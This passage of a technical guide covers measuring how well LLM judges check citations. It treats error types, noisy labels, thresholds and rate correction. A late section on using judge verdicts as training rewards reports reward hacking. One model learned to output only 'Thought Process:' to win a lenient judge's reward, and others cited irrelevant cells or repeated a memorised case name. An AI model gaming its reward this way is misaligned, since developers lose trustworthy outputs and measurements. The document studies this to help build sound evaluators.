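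Li and colleagues give a clearer example of a missed detail. The claim is that a man was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor. The evidence describes him as apparently a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated the two descriptions as equivalent, but a leader can lose favour without betraying anyone.

Within the missed-detail category, false acceptances and false rejections had nearly opposite causes. GPT-3.5 made an inference that the evidence didn't justify in 41% of the false acceptances, and failed to make a justified inference or summary in 39% of the false rejections. A general instruction to be stricter would therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, which fits the earlier finding that stricter prompts mostly replace one kind of error with the other.

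### Different information, and a mistake in the analysis

The 26.8% in the table combines two categories. In 15.6% of the errors, the excerpt was ambiguous or lacked information needed for a verdict, and in 11.2% Li and colleagues thought the label didn't follow from the excerpt. They traced both to how people labelled the data. Annotators usually saw the whole web page and read an answer's claims in order, so they had information that the model didn't.

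One ambiguous case is the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The excerpt includes the title of that season's page and states that "Pickler" and her partner won. The annotator marked the claim unsupported, apparently because the excerpt omits her first name, while GPT-3.5 marked it supported. Most readers would probably agree with GPT-3.5, so this case is weak evidence that the model failed.

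Li and colleagues give a mistaken example of a label problem. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, 24 years will have passed by 2026 since Ireland last appeared in the finals. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues think the excerpt cannot justify the "supported" label. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label is right and the model failed to subtract. Error analysis, like labelling, needs a second reader to catch such mistakes.

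The shares also aren't rates for all of GPT-3.5's errors. Li and colleagues picked 25 false acceptances and 25 false rejections for four of the seven datasets, and read every error for the other three. On HAGRID, the published error rates imply about 214 false acceptances and 55 false rejections, so equal samples greatly overrepresent false rejections.

A developer who samples this way can correct for it with the totals from step 1. Suppose missed details caused 20 of the 25 sampled false acceptances on HAGRID and 10 of the 25 false rejections. The plain share is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The weighted share is

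(214 × 0.80 + 55 × 0.40) / (214 + 55) = 72%.

The analysis of GPT-4 covers every error, so it doesn't have this problem. But it includes so few errors that moving three from one category to another would change each category's share by eight percentage points.

### Why contradictions and partial support are hard

A contradicted claim usually resembles its source closely. The Amazon claim names the same company, job and website as its cited page and differs only in a few digits. An evaluator that responds to overall similarity will accept the claim. GPT-4 and the trained models in the 2023 tests did badly on contradictions for this reason, most often labelling them attributable.

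Partial support can be even harder to detect, because nothing in the source conflicts with the claim. The evaluator has to notice that the source doesn't support one word or phrase. Judges often failed to do this in CAQA, the benchmark built from a knowledge graph.

The missing support may be for the strength of a claim and not for any separate fact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, collected examples from cited answers:

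- A passage states that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague. The claim drops "may".
- A passage puts the number of people each Ebola patient infects at typically 1.5 to 2.0. The claim gives 2.0.
- A trial covered children with a type of prolonged seizure. The claim is about patients in general.

One study tested whether judges notice when a claim goes slightly beyond its evidence, using 198 pairs of claims written for the test. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but only one stays within the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash scored each claim separately. A judge passed only if it gave the justified claim a higher score.

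When the prompt asked only whether the evidence supported the claim, the four judges failed on 47.2% of the pairs. They failed on 24.5% when it asked whether the evidence justified the strength of the claim and listed five kinds of overstatement. Removing the list left the failure rate at 24.5%, and naming irrelevant criteria instead gave 50.9%. The improvement therefore came from asking about strength, and a developer can add that question without predicting every form of exaggeration.

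A tie counts as a failure whether the judge accepts both claims or rejects both, so these failure rates may be higher than the false-acceptance rates. The published scores show that almost all failures under the stricter prompt were ties. With each verdict scored 1 or 0, the judges ordered 598 of 792 pairs correctly. The average difference between the two scores is 0.754, which implies that the overstated claim scored higher in only about one pair. The other failures were ties or unusable replies. The judges therefore accepted at most 24.5% of the overstated claims, and fewer if they rejected both claims in some of the ties.

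Overstated relationships, such as an association turned into a cause, were the easiest to detect. Errors in numbers and dates were harder, as were dropped qualifiers. A simple program that looks for changes such as "may" becoming "will" failed on 23.2% of all pairs, about as often as the judges with the stricter prompt. Wang and colleagues designed its rules around the same five kinds of error, which gives it an advantage on this test. It still failed on 44% of the pairs about dates, so it could only supplement a judge.

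Current models do better in tests on ordinary errors. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks citations to single pages of scanned documents, using both the page image and text extracted from it. The system detected 97.3% to 98.6% of 1,909 citation errors that language models had made while answering questions, depending on whether it ran with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

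The system caught all of the fully unsupported claims but missed between 11% and 21% of the 240 partly supported claims that annotators had identified. This rate is probably somewhat too high, because annotators looked only at claims on which at least one tested system had disagreed with the automatic label. The 240 would therefore exclude partly supported claims that every system flagged.

Recent models have improved more clearly on contradictions, at least on planted ones. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected nearly all negated claims. Naturally occurring contradictions are rare in recent test sets, so there is less evidence about subtle ones like the one about the Amazon salary.

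### How far human agreement limits the score

Even a perfect evaluator would disagree with some gold labels, because annotators make mistakes. Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose each annotator gives the right two-way label with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a² + (1 − a)².

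In the 2023 audit of search engines, pairs of annotators agreed on a little over 82% of judgements. Setting the expression to 0.82 gives a = 0.90. A perfect evaluator would score 90% against a single annotator's labels, so one that scored 88% would have almost no room to improve. Using the majority label of three such annotators raises the limit to 97%, by the same calculation as for three runs of a judge.

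The same vague claim can mislead everyone who reads it, so real errors aren't independent, and agreement can be high even when many labels are wrong. Agreement also depends on which claims people are given. Two annotators in the *AtomCite* study agreed on 89% of the claims on which the system and the automatic label differed. When Seo and colleagues had pairs of people review claims with suspect labels, the pairs agreed only 52.4% of the time in the first round. Some of those claims involved long documents or specialist subjects, and each claim took about four minutes to review.

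### What happens when labels are wrong

That review covered 344 claims on which at least one of four language models had disagreed with the gold label and given reasons that passed three automatic checks for completeness, logic and use of the evidence. The disagreement was a model error for only 68 claims. The label was wrong for 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

The four-in-five figure can't be applied to all apparent errors, because the automatic checks selected cases in which the model had argued well. At least one model disagreed with the label on about 40% of the full set of 1,749 claims, or roughly 700. The label or the claim was at fault in 276 of those 700 (39%), even if the models were wrong in every case that nobody reviewed. This share may not hold for the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many vague claims and balanced the labels.

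The ambiguous claims fell into a few recognizable groups:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The document omits a person's full name |
| Wording | 30% | A key phrase has several meanings |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | The reader must know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numbers | 10% | The source has 1,000.3 and the claim has 1,000 |
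| Other | 3% | |

The Pickler claim would belong in the first group. A developer can settle many such cases in advance by writing a rule for each group, then giving the same rules to the annotators and the judge.

Removing the ambiguous claims and correcting the wrong labels changed the ranking of evaluators. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth out of nine, while o1 rose from third to second. Part of the change may come from using four language models to choose which labels people reviewed. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may tend to give similar verdicts.

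The cleaned data also casts doubt on how difficult ExpertQA is. Evaluators have scored around 60 on it for years, but on 86 cleaned claims, o1 had a macro-F1 of 83.8 and MiniCheck 78.8. The sample is small and easier than the original. In a separate check, the filter for vague claims had discarded 63 of 100 ExpertQA claims before anyone looked at the labels. Still, the scores suggest that vague claims and disputed labels cause much of the difficulty, and the specialist subject matter less than the name implies.

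### An audit that reversed a ranking

Labels made by a program can cause bigger problems. Qian and colleagues first labelled citations automatically by checking whether the cited page was on a list of pages known to contain the answer. This produced 2,468 apparent errors, but the list left out some pages that also supported the claim.

The researchers compared three systems: AtomCite, a version given only the extracted text, and a version that went through the same steps in one long conversation. Two annotators then reviewed all 914 claims on which any system's verdict differed from the automatic label. They saw the claim and the page, but not the labels or verdicts. They found 450 claims supported and 355 unsupported or partly supported. They disagreed about the other 109, which the researchers excluded. The remaining 1,554 claims kept the label "error".

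The table gives accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first column is reconstructed from the published detection and false-alarm rates.

| System | Automatic labels | After the audit | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite, image and text | 80% | 97.1% | 5.5% |
| Extracted text only | 89% | 91.4% | 43.8% |
| One long conversation | 77% | 89.6% | 16.9% |

The text-only version scored best under the automatic labels. Text extraction had missed some of the supporting evidence, so this version often failed to find support and flagged almost half of the supported claims. The automatic labels marked those claims as errors, so each false alarm counted as a success, and a program that flagged every claim would have scored 100%.

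Correcting only the labels that AtomCite disputed would have favoured AtomCite, so the audit's annotators also reviewed 306 claims that only the other two systems had disputed. About 2% of those had wrong labels, compared with 73% of the 608 that AtomCite had disputed. The annotators also checked 50 of the claims that no system had disputed and found no wrong labels. With a sample that small, up to 7% of the undisputed claims could still have wrong labels, which would be more than 100 claims.

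### Judges that rely on their own knowledge or prefer their own output

Even when the input and the label are both sound, a judge may base its verdict on something other than the source. For example, ChatGPT accepted a claim that Norway has 100,915 km of coastline and said that the cited page gave this figure. The page gave 2,650 km along a straight line and over 25,000 km at low resolution. ChatGPT also accepted a claim that Andrew Ng was an author of a paper, although the source's list of authors didn't include him.

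Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on what it learned in training. That could explain the coastline figure, which may well have appeared in its training data. It doesn't explain the second case, because the claim there was false. In that case, ChatGPT may have repeated the claim as if it were evidence.

A developer can test for both problems by taking supported claims and deleting the supporting passage from each source. The judge should then reject every claim. If the claims it still accepts are mostly famous facts, it is probably relying on facts learned in training. If it accepts obscure claims just as often, it is more likely to be matching topics or repeating the claim.

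A judge's preference for its own model's output is harder to detect. Qian and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models favour text they generated, so they avoided using one to assign their labels. Counting how often a judge accepts its own model's claims doesn't measure this bias, because those claims may be better supported. A fair test needs human labels and two judges built on different models, each checking claims from both models.

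Suppose judge A accepts 20% of the unsupported claims written by its own model, model A, and 12% of those written by model B. Judge B accepts 16% of the same claims from model A and 14% of those from model B. Both judges miss model A's unsupported claims more often, judge A by 8 percentage points and judge B by 2. The 6-point difference between those gaps is the part that could reflect a bias, though with small samples it could also be chance.

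### Judges that follow a label instead of the text

Developers often add information to the judge's prompt, such as a document's status. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that information is incomplete. Their judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. This is a different question from whether the document supports the answer, but the judge is in a similar position because it sees both the evidence and a summary of the evidence's status.

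The documents were RFCs, the numbered technical standards of the internet. The publisher records which RFC has replaced which, so the correct answers were known. The researchers chose 48 replacements and, for each, wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, after deleting any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. They then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as in force.

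The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught. A catch counted only if the judge gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
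| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Gemini's catches fell from 23 to 1, and in all 23 cases it then missed, it reported no problem. The loss was nearly as large when the record truthfully stated that no replacement was recorded, so a false statement wasn't needed to cause it. The result held when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves shared 12 documents.

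The judges may have detected the conflict but had no way to report it. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" as a possible finding, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 documents, while none of the other three judges used it for more than three. Adding such an option takes little effort, and it would let a person review many of the conflicts that Gemini would otherwise leave unreported.

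A warning about the record restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Gemini wrongly flagged six of these documents when given only the texts, none when also given the record, and six again when the warning was added. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other in each case.

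An attribution evaluator can have the same problem if its prompt includes a source's reputation, a search engine's relevance score or an earlier checker's verdict. A developer can test for this by running the judge with and without that information on claims for which the information is known to be wrong or missing. The test also needs matched claims that are correct. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations from the texts, nearly as many as the leading judges. But it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the same documents for a date when they were still in force.

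## Setting the threshold and reporting the result

Many attribution evaluators, such as AutoAIS, produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Moving the threshold makes the same evaluator stricter or more lenient, so it changes which claims the evaluator flags and what share of citations a developer reports as bad.

### Which error costs more

Suppose the score s is an accurate probability that the source supports the claim. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − s) × C<sub>FA</sub>, where C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false acceptance. Flagging it has an expected cost of s × C<sub>FR</sub>, where C<sub>FR</sub> is the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

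s > C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + C<sub>FR</sub>).

If a false acceptance and a false rejection do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance does four times as much harm, as it might in a medical leaflet, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a false rejection does four times as much harm, perhaps because the product deletes flagged sentences, the threshold falls to 0.2.

Scores are often unreliable as probabilities, so it's safer to measure both error rates at several settings on labelled claims and add up the harm from each kind of error. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give figures for such a comparison in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They ran AttrScore-3B, the Flan-T5 model trained on repurposed data, on 802 SciFact claims with two prompts. Changing the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold. In the table, recall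 is the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The lower rows apply those rates to 1,000 claims.

| | High-recall prompt | Standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| Specificity | 48.3% | 72.2% |
| *If 900 of the claims are supported:* | | |
| False rejections | 52 | 118 |
| False acceptances | 52 | 28 |
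| *If 500 of the claims are supported:* | | |
| False rejections | 29 | 66 |
| False acceptances | 259 | 139 |

When 900 claims are supported, the standard prompt prevents 24 false acceptances but adds 66 false rejections, so it is better only if a false acceptance is at least 2.75 times as bad as a false rejection. When 500 are supported, it is better even if a false acceptance is only a third as bad. A choice based on error rates therefore requires an estimate of the share of bad citations, which an accurate probability already reflects.

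Goo and colleagues chose the high-recall prompt because they consider discarding a genuine citation worse than an extra review. But their system sends flagged citations to a reviewer instead of deleting them, so a false rejection mostly takes some of the reviewer's time. Their reasoning leaves out the harm done by a bad citation that nobody reviews.

### Five unsupported rates for the same answers

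The main experiment by Goo and colleagues shows how much a published result can depend on the evaluator. They had four open language models answer questions about scientific papers, both alone and with the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that search the literature and write cited answers. Five evaluators checked the same citations, and the share they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

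Before using the evaluators, the researchers measured their error rates on 208 human-labelled SciFact claims. The last column of the table gives the number of flags on a sample of 300 citations from the generated answers, calculated from the published shares. That comparison included only three of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Recall | Specificity | Flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 13 |
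| OpenScholar's citation checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 20 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for checking answers against sources | 0.30 | 0.96 | |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 53 |

AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and the NLI model separate supported from unsupported SciFact claims about equally well, with ROC AUCs of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90 and overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the difference in their recall and specificity therefore comes from the threshold each one uses. Lowering the NLI model's threshold would probably make it label about as many claims as supported as AttrScore-3B does.

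Rates of unsupported claims from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same evaluator in the same way. Other fields have this problem too. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges checked answers from two versions of a dental hygiene coach for hallucinations, and their flag rates ranged from 3.5% to 39%. Without expert labels, nobody could tell whether the strictest judge had found real errors that the others missed.

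### What the evaluators agree on

On the sample of 300, the three evaluators seem to agree on which citations are supported but not on which to flag. Goo and colleagues measure agreement on flags as

2 × (flagged by both) / (flags by A + flags by B),

and agreement on supported citations in the same way. For the three pairs of evaluators, agreement is 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations and only 0.27 to 0.30 on flags.

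The high figures are less impressive than they look, because two evaluators that accepted 96% and 93% of citations at random would still agree on most acceptances. By chance, the three pairs would score 0.87 to 0.94 on supported citations and 0.05 to 0.10 on flags. The evaluators agree on flags far more than chance would predict, but not enough to make any one list of flags trustworthy.

The published figures also make it possible to reconstruct how many flags each pair shared.

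| Pair | Flagged by both | Only by the first | Only by the second | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and NLI model | 9 | 4 | 44 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| NLI model and GPT-4o | 11 | 42 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The NLI model flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore-3B flagged. Their agreement is low mainly because the NLI model flagged four times as many citations overall, and a common threshold might bring them much closer. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but only five of the same ones, so they disagree about individual citations, and changing a threshold is less likely to fix that.

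### Correcting the rate for the evaluator's errors

If an evaluator's error rates are known, a developer can estimate the true unsupported rate from the number of flags. Let u be the true rate. The evaluator flags some unsupported claims correctly and some supported claims by mistake, so

observed rate = specificity × u + (1 − recall) × (1 − u).

Solving for u gives

u = (observed rate + recall − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

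This correction comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. The evaluator in the first section flagged 8 claims out of 100, with a recall of 0.956 and a specificity of 0.4. For that evaluator, the formula gives 0.036 / 0.356, or 10%, which is the true rate in the example.

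For AttrScore-3B, with an observed rate of 3% and its SciFact error rates, it gives

u = (0.03 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.54 − 1) = −0.07 / 0.44 = −0.16.

A rate can't be negative. An evaluator that wrongly flags 10% of supported claims would flag about 10% of the citations even if all were supported, yet AttrScore-3B flagged only 3%. Its recall on the generated answers must therefore be higher than 0.90. The estimate is still −7% with its recall of 0.942 on the larger SciFact set. For the 300 sampled citations, the estimate is −126% for GPT-4o and −261% for the NLI model. The error rates measured on SciFact clearly do not carry over to the generated answers.

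They don't carry over well even within SciFact. With the standard prompt, AttrScore-3B's recall was 0.66 on the 208 claims and 0.87 on the other 802. Specificity is also unlikely to transfer, because the 71 unsupported claims among the 208 are all contradicted by their evidence, while bad citations in generated answers may more often be extrapolatory.

This undermines part of Goo and colleagues' explanation for the spread. They attribute much of it to strict evaluators rejecting good citations, and cite the NLI model's recall of 0.25 on SciFact. If the model had the same recall on the generated answers, it would have flagged about 75% of the citations, but it flagged 18%. Most of its extra flags may still be mistakes, but we can't tell from the SciFact figures how many are.

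Human labels on the generated answers would settle much of this. Between them, the three evaluators flagged only 62 to 66 of the 300 citations, which one person could check in about a day. Checking a random sample of the remaining citations would give an estimate of how many bad ones all three missed.

### When the correction is worth using

The correction requires error rates that apply to the claims being measured. Lee and colleagues show that the share of unsupported claims can differ between the labelled set and the product, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. Their formula for the uncertainty also shows how many labels the correction needs:

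standard error = √[f(1 − f)/N + u²t(1 − t)/m<sub>u</sub> + (1 − u)²r(1 − r)/m<sub>s</sub>] / (r + t − 1),

where f is the observed rate among N claims, r is recall measured on m<sub>s</sub> supported claims, and t is specificity measured on m<sub>u</sub> unsupported claims.

Suppose an evaluator flags 12% of 10,000 citations as unsupported, and people have labelled 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims from the same product. The evaluator passes 95% of the supported claims (recall) and flags 80% of the unsupported ones (specificity). The corrected rate of unsupported citations is 9.3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points either way. Over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in recall, since most citations are supported. Labelling 336 supported and 64 unsupported claims instead would reduce the margin to 3.2 points.

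But having people label 400 randomly chosen citations, without using the evaluator, would give a margin of about 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers. The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse the same error rates for many later batches, checking occasionally that they haven't changed.

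Comparing two systems is riskier, because an evaluator may have different error rates on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same recall and specificity widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in error rates. This value was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

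PPI++ did better, though its estimate of Gemma's lead, 14.9 points, was too high. The method starts from the average human label for each system, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on all answers and its average on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, this adjustment gets little weight. PPI++ needs separate human labels for each system, which is also a sensible requirement when comparing systems on their citations.

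The rates must also be measured on the same unit. A recall measured on single sentences can't correct the share of whole answers with at least one flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, gives a similar mismatch as a reason to treat its corrected figures as only a rough guide.

### A threshold that catches a chosen share of bad citations

A developer may care less about the overall rate than about how many bad citations get through. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold so that the evaluator catches at least a chosen share of them. Suppose the developer will tolerate missing 10%, and has 99 unsupported claims with human labels:

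1. Score all 99 claims with the evaluator.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number.
4. Use the 90th smallest score as the threshold, τ.
5. Flag every new claim that scores τ or less.

The proof that this catches a new unsupported claim with a probability of at least 90% takes three lines:

1. Assume the new claim's score and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely.
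2. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties.
3. It is at or below τ exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100.

Ties can only raise that probability, because the rule flags a claim that scores exactly τ. The proof holds even for a poor evaluator. The rule still catches 90% of the unsupported claims, but τ has to be so high that it flags many supported ones too.

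The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 claims the developer might have drawn. With a particular set, the true catch rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Very small sets don't work. With eight claims, k is 9 but there is no ninth score, so the developer would have to flag everything.

Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore-3B on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. They made 1,375 unsupported examples by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. The method caught 90% of held-out examples of this kind, as intended. They then applied the same thresholds to the 71 unsupported claims from SciFact.

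| Target | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

The QASA examples were too easy. AttrScore-3B gave them an average probability of support of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the SciFact claims, so a threshold of 0.42 caught most of the QASA examples but missed most of the SciFact ones. The two sets of scores aren't exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Goo and colleagues say contradictions are an especially hard test for their evaluator, and they expect the catch rate on ordinary bad citations to fall between the two columns.

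Recalibrating on the SciFact claims raised the threshold to 0.83 and the catch rate to 90%, though that rate was apparently measured on the same 71 claims used to set the threshold. The evaluator would now flag about 46% of the citations in the generated answers, compared with 2.5% to 6.1%, depending on the system, at the original threshold. A reviewer could easily check the smaller number, but checking 46% saves only about half the work of checking every citation.

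The calibration claims therefore have to come from the developer's own product. Goo and colleagues advise labelling at least 200 flagged citations, but calibrating on those would bias the threshold. It would leave out the unsupported claims that the evaluator accepted, which have the highest scores. The threshold would then be too low, and the evaluator would miss more than the stated share of unsupported claims. A random sample of citations avoids this but takes more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 unsupported ones means labelling about 2,000.

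Changing the threshold can't make an evaluator suitable for a task it wasn't built for. Goo and colleagues ran AttrScore-3B on 843 examples from PubMedQA, where the label is whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. Cohen's kappa was 0.02, almost exactly chance. They expected this because whether evidence supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is correct, but a broken evaluator would also score near zero.

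### Using the verdict as a reward

Developers can also use an evaluator to train the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 for each citation that the evaluator accepts. The average reward is therefore the evaluator's recall for a supported citation and 1 − specificity for an unsupported one. These averages would be 0.90 and 0.46 with AttrScore-3B's SciFact rates, and 0.25 and 0.03 with the NLI model's.

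Both evaluators still reward good citations more than bad ones, but training a model with each would probably produce different habits. Leung and colleagues argue that a model trained with a lenient judge learns to exploit the bad citations it accepts. They also argue that a strict judge rarely rewards even good citations, and may lead the model to hedge or cite less. They didn't train a model to test this.

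Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned to write programs while the researchers randomly changed some of its rewards. When 5% of correct programs were rejected and 5% of incorrect ones were accepted, the model's best score was 0.892. When the share of correct programs rejected rose to half, its best score was 0.896. Each setting had only one random seed, so the small differences mean little.

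Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". An attribution evaluator that accepts any claim containing enough of the source's phrases would have a similar weakness, since a model could learn to copy phrases without keeping their meaning.

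The threshold can change what a model learns in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes training models to admit when they don't know an answer. With a lenient judge, wrong answers kept earning rewards. One model trained this way declined to answer half as often as when it was trained with an answer key, and gave twice as many wrong answers. With a stricter judge, the model learned to decline. The judge checked answers rather than citations, but choosing between a doubtful citation and none is similar to choosing whether to answer.

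*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026), the most detailed experiment on citations, trained six small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step. The reward included an NLI model's score for how well the cited cells supported each step, and also covered the answer, the format and the number of cells cited. The average support score rose from 0.22 after imitation training to 0.83 after reinforcement learning, and answers improved slightly.

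Two variations show the effect of each part of the reward. When the reward left out the support score, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cited real cells that had almost nothing to do with its reasoning, and its support score was 0.03 instead of 0.97. Without the penalty for citing too many cells, models cited five or six per step instead of one or two. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a similar penalty to stop a search agent from citing every document it finds.

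The score of 0.83 is probably too high, because the same NLI model produced both the rewards and the final scores. The outputs also became 40% to 55% shorter, and some models wrote only one step. Restating a single cell can easily earn a high support score but explains little. Nobody checked the citations by hand, and Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call doing so the most pressing next step.

Rewards that cover only part of the task can make the rest worse:

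- *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a reward that encouraged a legal model to produce citations. Citations per answer rose about tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61. Of the 12 case names in a sample of its answers, five were the same one, "Boxx v. Long", which the model had probably memorised as a pattern.
- *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) tested a reward for citations alone. Citation F1 rose by 56% on familiar material but fell by 10% on tax law, and the answers became less complete and less consistent than before training.
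- *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined three search agents trained to give correct answers, with no reward for citations. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the training had no measurable effect on how often they attached a source that hadn't produced the sentence. In the other, it made the problem slightly worse.

A reward therefore has to cover both the answer and the citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that search agents trained this way consistently beat agents rewarded only for the final answer. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, also discourages leaving citations out, by giving an uncited sentence full marks only if the judge decides that it doesn't need a citation.

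An evaluator's error rates can also change during training, as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A different evaluator or people should then judge the result.

### What a report should state

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good model for reporting a corrected rate, although its judge compared review comments. It gives the counts behind both error rates (61 correct out of 70 and 91 out of 94), includes their uncertainty in the confidence interval, and states the assumption that the same rates hold for all 65,704 pairs the judge compared. The checklist below draws on this paper and on recommendations from Fiedler, Gupta and Joshi, and Goo and colleagues. The right-hand column describes the imaginary product from the worked example.

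| State | Example |
|---|---|
| The evaluator, its version, its prompt and its threshold | An open 8-billion-parameter judge, prompt printed in full, threshold 0.5 |
| What counts as support | Every part of the claim; partial support counts as unsupported |
| How claims and evidence were prepared | Whole sentences, with the full text of all cited pages joined |
| What happened to missing pages and malformed replies | 600 citations excluded because the page didn't load; 14 replies rerun |
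| The raw result, with counts | 1,200 of 10,000 citations flagged (12%) |
| Recall and specificity, and the labelled claims behind them | 0.95 on 200 supported claims and 0.80 on 200 unsupported ones, all from this product |
| Who labelled the claims and how often they agreed | Two people independently, 91% agreement, a third to settle differences |
| The corrected rate, the method and the interval | 9.3%, by the formula above, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 13.1% that includes uncertainty in recall and specificity |
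| For a comparison, the error rates on each system | Measured separately, with both systems answering the same questions |
| For a guaranteed catch rate, the source of the calibration claims and the cost | 99 unsupported claims from a random sample; also the share of all citations flagged |
| Whether anyone used the evaluator to train the system or choose its citations | No; if yes, a second evaluator or human labels for the final result |
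| What the verdict leaves out | Whether the cited pages are themselves correct |
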